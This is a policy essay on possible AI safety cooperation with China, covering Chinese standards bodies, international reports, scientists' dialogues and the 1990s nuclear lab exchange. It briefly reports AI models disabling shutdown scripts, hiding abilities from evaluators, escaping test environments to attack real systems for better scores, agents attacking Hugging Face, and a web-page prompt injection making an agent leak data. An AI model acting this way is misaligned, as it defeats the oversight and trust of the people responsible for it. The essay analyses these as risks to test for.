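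Most Chinese developers seem to have done less. Contacts told Graylin and colleagues in July 2026 that frontier laboratories treated safety as a compliance matter and largely did not prioritise loss of control. Several argued that American limits on chips made this worse, because a laboratory short of computing power will cut testing first. People who want more chips have an interest in making that argument, but the incentive they describe is real. By October there were signs of change. AI Safety in China reported a staged release of GLM-5.3, a new safety department at ByteDance and limits on cyber offence in Kimi.

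### The national framework

TC260 has published an AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. The frameworks show foreigners which risks the Chinese state is willing to name.

The first version included the possibility that a future AI might gather resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control, according to The Standard. Version 2.0 added a sudden leap in intelligence to this scenario, along with a principle of preventing loss of control. It also paid more attention to the misuse of open-source models. In the Carnegie Endowment article *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) considered this added attention significant because China publishes so many open-source models. They found the proposed remedy unsatisfying because it amounted to a sentence about strengthening assessments.

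TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) came out on 14 September, ten days before a planned meeting between Trump and Xi. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the drafters included two bodies close to the regulator, the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the Cyberspace Administration's data and technology centre. The framework calls for research into agreed rules on catastrophic risk and for AI to remain under human control at all times. It describes models that disabled a shutdown script, models that hid their abilities from evaluators, and models that broke out of a test environment and attacked real systems to improve their scores. A British evaluator could have written most of this passage, and the last description fits what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face in July.

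The same document makes innovation the first priority and lists foreign export controls as a risk to AI safety, because they can cut off the supply of chips and software. It also covers threats to the state's ideological security and "cognitive warfare", according to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*. An appendix on trustworthy AI includes respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides. In OhmyNews' interpretation, Americans worry about technology escaping human control, while China worries about it escaping the order of state and society.

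An institute could agree with the framework's passage on models that deceive their evaluators and reject its passage on ideology. It couldn't endorse the whole framework, and the Chinese government would probably cite any general praise as support for all of it.

### Which documents bind developers

The documents on content have more force than those on catastrophic risk.

| Document | Force | Main subject |
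|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures, 2023 | Binding regulation | Public generative AI services, especially their content |
| National standard for generative AI, 2025 | Formally a recommendation, but it supports registration and official assessment | 31 risks, mostly in content |
| Policy on AI agents, May 2026 | Government policy that sets duties for developers | Includes "operational loss of control" |
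| National standard on agent safety | Mandatory when finished; still in drafting in September 2026 | AI agents |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, 2026 | Recommendations | Everything from false statements to catastrophe |
| Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia's framework, 2025 | Voluntary | Frontier risks |

After the 2023 measures, the Cyberspace Administration did not rush to add binding law and kept its influence through TC260's yearly framework, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. AI Safety in China reported that new AI provisions in existing law created no binding duties for developers in 2025. The Chinese foreign ministry described version 3.0 of the framework as a set of recommendations, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026).

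The work on agents could change this. The May 2026 policy calls for developers to improve their ability to notice, interrupt and reverse an agent's improper actions. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia, told Reuters that a mandatory standard for agent safety would be the first in the world. If such a standard includes tests for agents that resist interruption, Chinese developers will have a legal reason to care about loss of control, and foreign institutes will have a specific text to discuss.

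Officials have also begun to talk about the subject in public. Graylin and colleagues concluded in July that Chinese regulators cared mostly about content and were unlikely to be interested in proposals about loss of control, and that proposals about terrorists and criminals would do better. But on 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration, called for particular vigilance over frontier models that escape test environments and attack outside systems. This was only a speech, but the Cyberspace Administration writes the content rules.

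### The standards group and its vice-chairs

On 20 March 2026 TC260 set up WG9, a working group for AI safety. A group that also dealt with quantum computing and other new technologies had previously handled the subject. WG9's chair is Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, so the person in charge of China's most detailed frontier tests now also leads the drafting of national standards.

AI Safety in China lists four vice-chairs. Wei Kai comes from CAICT and Zhang Zhen from CNCERT, the national computer emergency response team. Sheng Xiaobao comes from the Third Research Institute of the Ministry of Public Security, the police institute that helped draft the content standard. Hou Yuanwei comes from the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, which foreign security researchers have linked to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service.

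At the group's first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for efforts to anticipate frontier risks and explore whether countries could recognize each other's evaluation results. Four days later, TC260 published its priorities for the year. They included agent safety and safeguards for models, as well as data protection and services that imitate human personalities, but not biological misuse.

### What mutual recognition would require

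Mutual recognition works well for electrical plugs because countries agree on what a safe plug is and can inspect the laboratories that test them. In AI, a laboratory can accept another's measurement, such as "this model solved 15 of 40 hacking challenges with these settings", without sharing its political values. A verdict such as "this model is safe" also depends on a pass mark and a list of what counts as harm. If a British institute recognised a pass under the Chinese content standard, it would be accepting that criticism of China's system is a safety defect.

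Even a measurement requires some trust. Both laboratories would need to record the same settings, which the Network's guidance explains how to do, and to believe that the developer had not trained on the questions. The Chinese standard suggests that developers build a bank of risk questions, use it to improve the model and test again. This is a sensible way to remove faults, but it makes the later score less informative. Keeping the questions secret avoids this problem, but the other side has to trust a test it has never seen.

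Cooperation could begin with open-weight models. If Shanghai AI Lab reports a score for GLM-5.2, a foreign institute can download the same weights and repeat part of the test. After several such checks, each would know whether the other's results were reliable. Results for unreleased models would be far more valuable, but the lab has no known power to demand access to those models, so it has few such results to share.

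### How much agreement on values a test needs

Democracies and China cannot share safety tests of a model's content because they disagree about what a safe model is, starting with which subjects are prohibited. This difference in values is a weaker objection to sharing other safety tests.

Biological tests require very little agreement on values. In one of Shanghai AI Lab's tests, a model must find the mistake in a laboratory procedure, since someone who can fix failed experiments is closer to making a weapon. The correct answer is the same in any political system, and an epidemic would spread across borders. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, in Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*, accepted that such weapons threaten both the United States and China and that dealing with them will eventually require cooperation. He doubted whether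 China would make serious commitments and keep them, which is a different problem from disagreement over values.

Tests of hacking ability are just as easy to score, but the two governments want different things from the results. Both have agencies that break into foreign networks, and a test result that shows how dangerous a model is also shows how useful it would be to those agencies. In September 2026 China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure. Two testers could also agree on what a model can do and still disagree on how often it should refuse requests. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July attack on its systems because more tightly restricted American models were less help.

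Loss of control is the most promising subject for cooperation. A model that hides its abilities or resists being switched off is a problem for both a Communist Party official and an American company. Testers also have a practical interest in the subject. According to The Standard, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around a UK AISI test environment in August. The two sides may disagree about which humans should be in control, but a test of whether an agent stops when told to works the same way for any operator.

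Another reason to prefer tests for loss of control is that they need fairly little agreement on values and are fairly safe to share, although some, such as those for self-replication, require care. Biological and hacking tests also need little agreement on values, but sharing them is dangerous. Content tests are harmless to share but useless without common values.

Alignment, which means training a model to pursue the goals its developers intend, falls somewhere in the middle. The methods are much the same whatever the goals are. But Shanghai AI Lab defines dishonesty as a statement that contradicts what the model believes and is meant to make a person accept it as true. By that definition, a model that has learned the history of Tiananmen from its training data and then denies it to satisfy the content rules is being dishonest. The lab found in its own experiment that a small amount of flawed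 training could make a model dishonest about other things. It would be worth testing whether censorship has the same effect, but a Chinese laboratory seems very unlikely to publish the answer.

### Techniques that also serve censorship

Critics make a strong case that technical tests are not neutral, because the same tools can protect the public and control it. A classifier that recognises questions about nerve gas can be retrained to recognise questions about a banned religious group. Training that makes a model harder to jailbreak also makes its political refusals harder to get around. The 2025 standard requires companies to scan what users type and to have rules for suspending those who repeatedly enter illegal content. It also requires models that run on a personal device to keep safety logs. A foreign expert who helped improve these systems could not limit the improvements to preventing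 bioweapons misuse.

However, China has filtered the internet for decades, and its companies have more practice at it than any AI safety institute, so foreign advice would probably add little. The objection also applies much more to some kinds of help than to others. A better method for filtering users' questions would be directly useful to a censor, but a test of whether a model can hide its abilities would be almost no help. An institute can discuss such tests and decline to discuss filtering, even if this leaves out some useful safeguards against misuse.

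### Legitimacy

The other objection is that meeting WG9's leadership would mean meeting the police ministry that pursues Chinese dissidents, and Beijing might gain more from a photograph of the meeting than from the discussion. Graylin and colleagues report a sceptical view that cooperation could lend respectability to Chinese content rules. Critics in ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* expect Beijing to use talks as cover while it complains about export controls. The article concedes that this may be true, but adds that China has paid more attention to AI risks as models have improved.

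According to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, some Chinese experts believe that China already has a fairly complete system of AI rules, and ask why the United States, without even a basic federal framework, should lead the discussion of safety. China does regulate AI more, but much of what it regulates is speech.

Graylin agrees with the sceptics about Beijing's motives but thinks they are wrong about the consequences. He would judge an arrangement by whether it improves on the present situation and gives each side something new to check. A shared test for agents that ignore instructions to stop could meet that standard, but a joint declaration on "safe and healthy" AI would not.

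It also matters which security body takes part. In March 2026 CNCERT warned Chinese users that hidden instructions on web pages could make the popular agent OpenClaw leak their data, a weakness that CAISI also tests for. If an AI agent attacked networks in several countries, CNCERT would be one of the first Chinese bodies that foreign governments needed to reach. A safety institute would have much less reason to meet the police institute, and could avoid doing so by dealing with the evaluation team at Shanghai AI Lab. However, Zhou leads both the lab and the working group, so the safety institute should expect the vice-chairs to hear about those dealings.

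## Scientific reports and unofficial dialogues

Zhou Bowen, who leads both Shanghai AI Lab and China's working group on AI safety standards, also helps steer the Singapore Consensus, an international research agenda. Staff of the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes have contributed to it. Chinese and Western experts have also worked together on the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the Bletchley Park summit, and on shared texts at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of private meetings of scientists and policy experts.

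### Advisers chosen by governments

The International AI Safety Report summarises published research on what general-purpose AI can do, what could go wrong and how to reduce the risks. Britain commissioned it from Yoshua Bengio. UK AISI hosts the secretariat until the participating countries agree on a permanent home, according to the UK government (2025). An interim version came out in May 2024, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026.

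The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out rules that let governments advise on the text but not veto it. Each country that attended the Bletchley summit nominates one member of an advisory panel, which meets at least twice per edition and comments on drafts. Bengio, as chair, picks the writers and makes the final decisions on the text. If panel members still disagree about a near-final draft, they can have their view recorded in a footnote or an appendix.

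In the UN's climate panel, by contrast, governments approve the summary line by line, which is slow but makes the result hard for any of them to disown later. Under Bengio's rules, China can't weaken a sentence about open-weight models by refusing to accept it, but it hasn't accepted the sentence either.

Bengio (2025), *International AI Safety Report*, lists Zeng Yi as China's nominee for the first edition. He was still on the panel in July 2025, when Britain updated its list of members (UK government, *International AI Safety Report*). Zeng sits on a national committee for AI governance (SCAI, *Yi Zeng*, 2025) and runs the Beijing institute that is not a member of CnAISDA. Foreign institutes should therefore expect to keep meeting more than one representative of China.

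Chinese experts had other roles in the 2026 edition. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang among 24 senior advisers, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was in the writing group. The companies that reviewed drafts included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, but no Chinese developer. The omission matters because DeepSeek or Alibaba could have given the writers unpublished information for the report's chapter on open-weight models.

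Bengio has confirmed that American officials commented on drafts of the 2026 International AI Safety Report but declined to back the final version. In July 2025, the US member of the report's panel was a lawyer at the Commerce Department, which oversees CAISI. The 29 remaining countries, including China, still backed the report, but this committed them to little because it does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it.

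For a safety institute, the most interesting part is the secretariat, where UK AISI staff collect the panel's comments, including those of China's nominee, and coordinate the edits that follow. This gives the institute regular working contact with someone the Chinese government chose, and the contact continued after the British spying row of November 2025. It also carries little risk for Britain, because the writers rely on published research. The rules do not require the secretariat to publish the panel's comments, so outsiders can't tell how much Zeng contributed, and it is hard to know what anyone learned.

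A UN scientific panel now covers some of the same topics. Its 40 members, including two from China and two from the United States, began their terms in February 2026, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). They released a preliminary report on 1 July (Fudan University (2026)). Beijing has long wanted the UN at the centre of AI governance, but the UN may not put safety first. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that, in consultations before that summer's UN talks on AI, governments were the only group to rank help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups chose safety. Bengio's team narrowed the 2026 edition of its report to risks at the frontier, partly to avoid duplicating the UN's work, so it is more useful than the UN panel's report to people who test models.

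### The Singapore Consensus

The first Singapore meeting, on 26 April 2025, brought together more than 100 people from 11 countries, including Zeng, to agree on which technical research would do most to make AI safe. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) explains how the organisers chose the topics. They started from the International AI Safety Report and about a dozen existing agendas, including those of UK AISI, NIST, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They then revised the text over several rounds of comments and kept the points on which researchers broadly agreed. This method favours uncontroversial topics, and most of the starting material was Western.

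A second meeting on 18 and 19 May 2026 produced a longer successor, published in July. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Five of the 14 steering committee members come from Chinese organisations: Zhou, Yao, Xue Lan, Ya-Qin Zhang and Brian Tse of Concordia AI. The contributors include staff of UK AISI, the EU AI Office and the Japanese and Korean institutes, but nobody from CAISI. Four contributors are from Shanghai AI Lab and two are from CAICT. Employees of Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also took part.

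Everyone contributed as an individual, so the text commits no institute, but it is the clearest example so far of institute staff and CnAISDA members working on the same technical document. China did not have to join the Network for this to happen, and CnAISDA did not have to represent anyone. Singapore, which belongs to the Network and has good relations with both Washington and Beijing, invited the people it wanted.

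The 2025 agenda had three parts: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling them once they are in use. The 2026 edition adds a fourth, on preparing society for misuse that prevention fails to stop. A companion report gives ten principles for managing AI agents, including that people must be able to interrupt them. If China's planned mandatory standard on agent safety borrows from that report, the Singapore process will have changed practice in a way outsiders can check.

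Casper and Mindermann argue that companies and countries that compete on AI still share an interest in much of the research on managing its risks. An accident anywhere can hurt people everywhere and turn the public against the technology, while a safety advance gives its inventor little competitive advantage. They compare this with Boeing and Airbus, which share information about aviation safety. Their examples for AI include thresholds for unacceptable risk, standards for risk management, some evaluations and some methods of verification.

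The claim is convincing for thresholds, because telling a rival at what point a developer would hold back a model doesn't help the rival build one. It is less convincing for tests of hacking ability. A state might use a good test to attack the country that shared it, a risk Airbus doesn't face when it shares a safety manual with Boeing. Casper and Mindermann make an exception for sensitive intellectual property, but dangerous knowledge needs one at least as much, and their priorities include harder tests of hacking ability.

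They also concede that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. A shared list of research topics can't provide those incentives.

### From Ditchley Park to London

Bengio, Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell convened the first of the International Dialogues in October 2023, at Ditchley Park near Oxford. The Safe AI Forum, an American organisation, runs the series. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* summarises the first four statements, which became steadily more specific.

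| Meeting | What the signatories called for | Signatories included |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, October 2023 | Coordinated research and governance to prevent unacceptable risks | Bengio, Yao, Russell, Zeng |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines that no AI system should cross | The heads of Z.ai and BAAI; ByteDance's head of research; the head of Singapore's institute |
| Venice, September 2024 | Emergency agreements between states, safety assurances from developers, research into verification | Z.ai's chief scientist; BAAI's director; the head of Singapore's institute |
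| Shanghai, July 2025 | Mandatory safety tests, verifiable red lines, research on systems that are safe by design | Two CAICT officials; a co-founder of the developer Stepfun; an Anthropic researcher |

In Beijing the signatories wanted to prohibit AI systems that can copy or improve themselves without human involvement, that seek power or deceive their creators, or that help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. Such a prohibition is of little use if nobody can tell whether a rival is obeying it, and in Venice they turned to that problem. By the Shanghai meeting they wanted an international body to coordinate standards and verification, but they had not settled how verification would work.

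Their view of loss of control also changed. The early statements treated it mainly as a future danger. In Shanghai, the signatories wrote that some systems already had the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' safety efforts. Concordia AI interpreted this shift as growing urgency. A fifth dialogue followed in London and was apparently the source of the April 2026 warning about AI-assisted hacking that Yao joined.

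AI systems have crossed at least one of the Beijing red lines, most clearly when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Neither the US nor the Chinese government had made the red lines binding, so crossing one had no automatic consequence.

The head of Singapore's institute signed the Beijing and Venice statements alongside BAAI's leaders. After the United States put BAAI on its Entity List in March 2025, nobody from BAAI signed the Shanghai statement or contributed to the 2026 Singapore Consensus. The listing may have made organisers or BAAI itself more cautious, though BAAI's absence could also be a coincidence, since Shanghai institutions were the local hosts in 2025.

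### The meeting at Fudan

On 10 March 2026, researchers from the Safe AI Forum met Chinese scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai. They compared how their countries regulate frontier AI and discussed international coordination, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026). Yaqi Li, who wrote the essay, has worked for two Fudan institutes and favours such contact, but reports no agreement or joint text. Much of what each side could have explained about its own rules was already public. Two Fudan academics had signed the Shanghai statement the previous summer, and the meeting probably mattered most for keeping up contact between dialogues, which makes the next statement easier to write.

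Li argues more broadly that research contacts survived the cooling of official relations because they never depended on governments. The best example is a dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua's CISS, which has held 12 rounds since 2019 with money from private foundations. It has produced a glossary of AI terms with American and Chinese definitions side by side, last updated in January 2026. The glossary is modestly useful to anyone translating *anquan*, which can mean either "safety" or "security". Li acknowledges, however, that there is no mechanism for bringing its definitions into NIST's standards work.

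### What governments did next

After the Beijing meeting, the IDAIS scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and chief executives, and IDAIS reports that the officials were enthusiastic. The scientists did the same with the new statement after the Shanghai meeting. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who signed the Shanghai statement, also met a vice minister of science and technology and Shanghai's party secretary, Chen Jining, one of the 24 members of the Politburo. The official summaries of his meetings mention safety but not which risks he raised.

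Chinese documents began to include more of the scientists' concerns. In January 2025, four months after Venice, TC260 published a draft plan covering 24 current and future standards. It proposed work on loss of control, alignment and agents, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). In February, China's revised emergency plan added AI safety to the risks officials must monitor, a list that also includes animal epidemics and financial anomalies.

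American scientists signed all four statements, but the US government took up none of the proposals. President Trump revoked his predecessor's main order on AI safety on his first day in office. In September 2025, two months after the Shanghai signatories asked for an international body to check compliance with red lines, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI.

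### Influence, or coincidence

The most direct evidence that the dialogues reached Chinese policy circles is a commentary on TC260's first safety framework, in a journal that the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center oversees. In it, experts from Zhongguancun Lab, a national laboratory, interpreted the framework for a security audience and quoted warnings from Hinton and from the Venice meeting's statement.

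Later Chinese proposals and tests also resemble the Beijing statement in wording. In July 2024, four months after the statement, Zhou Bowen proposed yellow and red lines for AI. A year later, the risks Shanghai AI Lab tested for included five of the six on the Beijing list, all but power-seeking. But Western companies had published similar lists, and Chinese institutions read those too. When CAICT asked companies how they were carrying out their safety commitments, it referred them to the frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab could therefore have chosen the same tests without the dialogues.

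The later careers of two participants are more suggestive. Wei Kai of CAICT signed the Shanghai statement, and Zhou took part in the dialogue. Eight months later, Zhou was chair and Wei vice-chair of the group that drafts China's AI safety standards. The organisers had presumably invited them because they were already influential, so their appointments can't be attributed to the dialogue. But it meant that both men had discussed deception and verifiable red lines with foreign scientists before they took charge of the standards.

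Domestic concern alone could explain much of the change. In February 2025 the Politburo discussed AI as a matter of public security, together with disasters and food safety. A research centre with close ties to the security authorities had recently published an essay on AI as a national security problem, covering risks that ranged from catastrophic misuse to China falling behind. Zheng Nanning, a scientist who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned in July that self-improving systems could escape human control, though he had signed none of the dialogues' statements.

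Another possibility is that Beijing wants to look responsible. At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang promised that China would not join reckless competition over AI, and called for a central role for the UN. Concordia noted that this fits China's usual criticism of American export controls. An action plan released at the Shanghai conference in July 2025 proposed shared platforms for safety tests that countries would recognise, but it was published in the conference's name and identified no government body to implement it.

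A wish for international standing explains the speeches better than it explains China's other actions. A government that only wanted to impress foreigners would have little reason to put AI in a domestic emergency plan or a technical committee's list of future standards. Domestic concern best explains why Chinese leaders took up AI safety at all. The dialogues probably had a smaller effect, helping to determine which dangers Chinese experts named and perhaps how soon. The American record supports this view, since well-known scientists there made the same case to a government that did not want to hear it, and they changed nothing.

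### The sceptics' case

Sceptics have good reason to doubt that agreement in these settings reveals much about China. The same few people take part repeatedly. Yao signed all four statements from Ditchley Park to Shanghai, advises the International AI Safety Report and helps steer the Singapore Consensus. Xue and Fu Ying signed three of the four. Beijing chose Zeng for Bengio's panel, and it can presumably discourage people whose views it dislikes from travelling. When three texts agree, they therefore don't count as three independent pieces of evidence.

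The selection happens on both sides, though. Bengio also appears in all three settings, and Russell signed the same four statements as Yao. Li points out that the Americans who attend unofficial talks and those who brief Congress on competition with China mostly work in separate professional circles. The dialogues bring together people who were already worried about AI. Participants can work out details they had not settled, such as how to verify a red line, but their discussions can't show how many others in either country share their worry.

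A related complaint is that Chinese participants repeat official positions. Li treats this as a practical problem for Western co-authors, who cannot easily tell whether a colleague's opinion is his own. One way to judge is to ask whether a statement would be awkward for Beijing. A call to keep AI under human control would not be, because Chinese leaders say the same. The 2026 Singapore Consensus makes a more awkward claim. It warns that some developers are close to releasing, without effective safeguards, open-weight models that could help people make biological weapons. China has defended open release since Bletchley, yet staff of Alibaba and CAICT are among the contributors. The call for international verification would also have consequences for Beijing, because inspectors would have to examine Chinese laboratories as well as American ones. Still, the Chinese contributors to either text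 might not defend it at home.

Information gathering is a reasonable concern because conferences offer many chances for conversation that never reaches the final text. At the Beijing dialogue the scientists shared their research agendas, and employees of leading American developers have attended several of the meetings. The risk is lowest for the International AI Safety Report, because panel members see drafts based on published work. It is higher when a participant has dinner with someone who knows what a company will release next. Participants from companies and institutes need the same limits on sharing unpublished test methods that would apply with a Chinese observer present at the Network.

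Li replies that Americans should treat the dialogues as a source of intelligence, not a concession, because the talks show them how Chinese thinking on AI is changing. This is partly right. Chinese scientists can already read most of what their Western colleagues publish, while few Western testers read Chinese, so Western visitors may well gain more from an honest conversation. But that requires Chinese participants who know what happens inside Chinese companies. Nobody from DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai, the three developers whose models CAISI has tested, signed in Shanghai or contributed in Singapore in 2026.

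## The US–China nuclear laboratory exchange of the 1990s

The closest precedent for technical safety work between the United States and China is the exchange between their nuclear weapons laboratories. Between 1995 and 1998, scientists from both countries ran workshops and joint projects, and in June 1998 they equipped a vault near Beijing to demonstrate how to guard nuclear material. Within a year, the exchange collapsed amid accusations that China had stolen American warhead designs. AI safety institutes would face some of the same conditions, including partners with military ties and a suspicious Congress.

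### From first visits to an approved programme

*A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker 2026) is the fullest account by a participant. Siegfried Hecker, who still defends the exchange, directed Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb, from 1986 to 1997. Chinese physicists had visited the laboratory since 1978, mostly to discuss basic science. By 1994 Hecker was helping Russian laboratories secure their plutonium after the Soviet collapse, and he wanted to know whether China had a similar problem. On his first trip to China, in March 1994, he found security at a civilian nuclear institute in Beijing lax or non-existent.

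He returned in October to visit the China Academy of Engineering Physics (CAEP), which designs China's warheads. His hosts talked openly about their work and even about the Tiananmen protests, but they did not mention that China was conducting a nuclear test that week.

By then Washington had approved regular contact. In July 1994 Robert Einhorn, a State Department official, asked the Department of Energy, which owns the American weapons laboratories, to set up scientific exchanges in support of arms control. *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle, 1998) describes the exchanges that followed. Prindle managed the China programmes at Sandia. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore also took part. The three laboratories worked mainly with CAEP, and the civilian China Institute of Atomic Energy also joined.

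Hecker had proposed that the exchange start with basic science, to build trust, and include warhead safety. At first the State Department allowed work only on arms control and the protection of nuclear material, and would consider other subjects case by case.

### How each side controlled the contact

Officials decided what the scientists could do but did not take part in the exchanges. On the American side, a group chaired by the State Department gave policy guidance and reviewed the results. Its members came from six bodies, including the Pentagon and the National Security Council. On the Chinese side, a committee of CAEP scientists approved each contact, and a military commission provided the money and gave final approval. Each country paid its own costs, whereas the United States had funded much of the work in Russia.

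Yang Fujia, the Chinese physicist who had arranged many of the early visits, warned Hecker not to mix scientific and official roles. As a scientist, Hecker could deal with CAEP directly, but as an official he would have to go through the military commission. CAEP's director could approve foreign scientific visits himself as long as no foreign officials were involved. The staff of an AI safety institute would find this advice hard to follow because they are both officials and technical experts.

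Hecker thought the American controls were stifling. The laboratories could not follow up the research they had discussed in October 1994, and they lost touch with many of the weapons scientists they had met. But when critics later called the exchange uncontrolled, its defenders could point to the same controls. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* (1999) maintains that elaborate controls had been in place from the beginning.

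### The vault, the export workshop and the refused experiment

The main project was a system for the protection, control and accounting of nuclear material. Protection keeps thieves out, control limits who can handle the material, and accounting reveals whether any is missing. The system's instruments could estimate how much material was in a closed container. One instrument, a neutron coincidence counter, detects neutrons that arrive almost together, as they do when a plutonium nucleus splits. The rate of these coincidences indicates the amount of plutonium.

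The Chinese supplied the vault, the nuclear material and the measuring instruments. The Americans supplied sensors, a computer that controlled entry and displayed alarms, and software to account for the nuclear material. Scientists from CAEP, Los Alamos and Sandia had worked out the specifications during visits to one another's laboratories. For a week in June 1998, they showed Chinese officials and nuclear managers how the parts worked together in a laboratory. The two sides were still discussing whether to install such a system at a working nuclear site.

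The second subject was export control. At a workshop in Beijing in August 1997, American scientists explained how they helped their government decide which technologies to control, review licence applications and train customs officers. Eighteen CAEP scientists travelled 28 hours to attend. China issued new rules on nuclear exports the same week, so the workshop is very unlikely to have influenced their text, but it could help with enforcement. A CAEP representative said afterwards that his academy knew the critical technologies and that the government would have to listen to it.

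In the 1990s, under American pressure and with American technical help, China set up its system for controlling exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2026), China now uses that system to threaten to restrict exports of rare earths, which American industry needs.

The third subject was monitoring compliance with the 1996 treaty that bans nuclear tests. Livermore and Los Alamos began a two-year project with a CAEP institute on tracing radioactive material in the air back to its source. The Americans also proposed that both countries share earthquake-sensor recordings of mining explosions, so that analysts would not mistake these for nuclear tests. CAEP declined because the work was outside its remit. The institute that had run China's nuclear tests declined because it feared the data could help foreigners work out the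 size of past explosions.

That fear was reasonable, because the shaking that a distant sensor records depends on the rock around an explosion as well as on the explosion's size. An analyst who knows the rock can estimate the size more accurately. Harold Agnew, a former Los Alamos director, took rock samples home from China's test site in 1982. American visitors later gathered details of the test tunnels' geology and depth, which The Foreign Service Journal credits with improving American estimates of the power of Chinese weapons. American critics of the exchange seldom took into account the military knowledge that the United States gained from contact with China's nuclear scientists.

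### The Cox Report

In 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican, to investigate whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its missiles. That October the committee widened its inquiry to the weapons laboratories. In 1995 an informant had given the CIA a Chinese document with details of the W-88, the most advanced American submarine warhead.

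The committee approved its report unanimously. The classified version came out on 3 January 1999 and a public version on 25 May, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Technology Acquisitions*. The committee accused China of stealing information on seven American warheads and said this had put China's design knowledge "on a par with our own". It also argued that the laboratory exchange gave Chinese visitors opportunities to target American weapons scientists, even though officials had restricted the discussions to arms control and accounting for nuclear material.

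The espionage that prompted the report was real. A government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah concluded that China had obtained classified warhead information by spying and had probably developed its weapons faster as a result. But the panel thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. It also recommended a separate assessment of the scientific contacts because they might have value for safety, but Congress largely ignored this advice.

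The case against the exchange itself was much weaker. The committee did not trace any specific loss to it, and the joint workshops began only in 1996, after the CIA had received the document about the W-88. The evidence against earlier visits is stronger. The Wisconsin Project's *Espionage and Diversions* (2017) cites a finding by the General Accounting Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, that China had obtained sensitive information during officially approved visits to the weapons laboratories.

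The report also contained mistakes. A participant in its drafting objected in the Arms Control Association's *Keep the Facts of the Cox Report in Perspective* that the report denied the United States had ever deployed a neutron bomb, when the country had deployed three types. Wolfgang Panofsky, a physicist who had long worked with Chinese colleagues, made the more important criticism in *Assessing the Cost vs. Benefit Of U.S.-Chinese Scientific Cooperation* that the committee had not weighed losses against gains.

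The politics had changed by the time these replies appeared. In March 1999 Los Alamos dismissed Wen Ho Lee, a scientist whom the FBI suspected of spying for China. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage. He later pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and the judge apologised to him for his treatment. Hecker is sceptical of the spying story but considers Lee's security violations egregious. American agencies and Congress discouraged further contact, and Beijing broke off relations with the weapons laboratories.

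### Why the weapons laboratories never resumed

In January 2004 Hu Side, a former head of CAEP, told Hecker that he wanted to resume the exchange. General Qian Shaojun, who oversaw China's weapons research, insisted on a letter from the Department of Energy stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. The head of the department's nuclear security agency could get the Bush administration to agree to "legal" but not to "beneficial". The wording mattered to the Chinese scientists because many people in China had believed the Cox Report and thought their country's nuclear pioneers had merely copied American work. Neither the Bush nor the Obama administration sent the letter.

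Civilian cooperation recovered. American laboratories helped protect radioactive material at 11 facilities near venues for the 2008 Beijing Olympics, and a jointly planned nuclear security training centre opened outside Beijing in 2016. This work changed real sites and went well beyond the 1998 demonstration. Hecker believes that some of the improvements reached the weapons complex through Chinese civilian colleagues, but no American has been able to check.

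Official work on nuclear security has since stopped as well, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, attributes to US–China rivalry. The centre now hosts unofficial talks, and NTI co-hosted the most recent on 28 and 29 July 2026 (NTI, 2026). *Containment Breach*, a recent report by the House Select Committee on China, criticises research ties between American laboratories and Chinese defence institutions, including CAEP. Hecker finds it alarmingly similar to the Cox Report.

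An AI safety institute could learn from General Qian's letter that both sides should record, while relations are good, what each has gained, because neither government will want to do so after a scandal. It also seems wise to work through civilian bodies where possible, since the civilian contacts were the ones that recovered.

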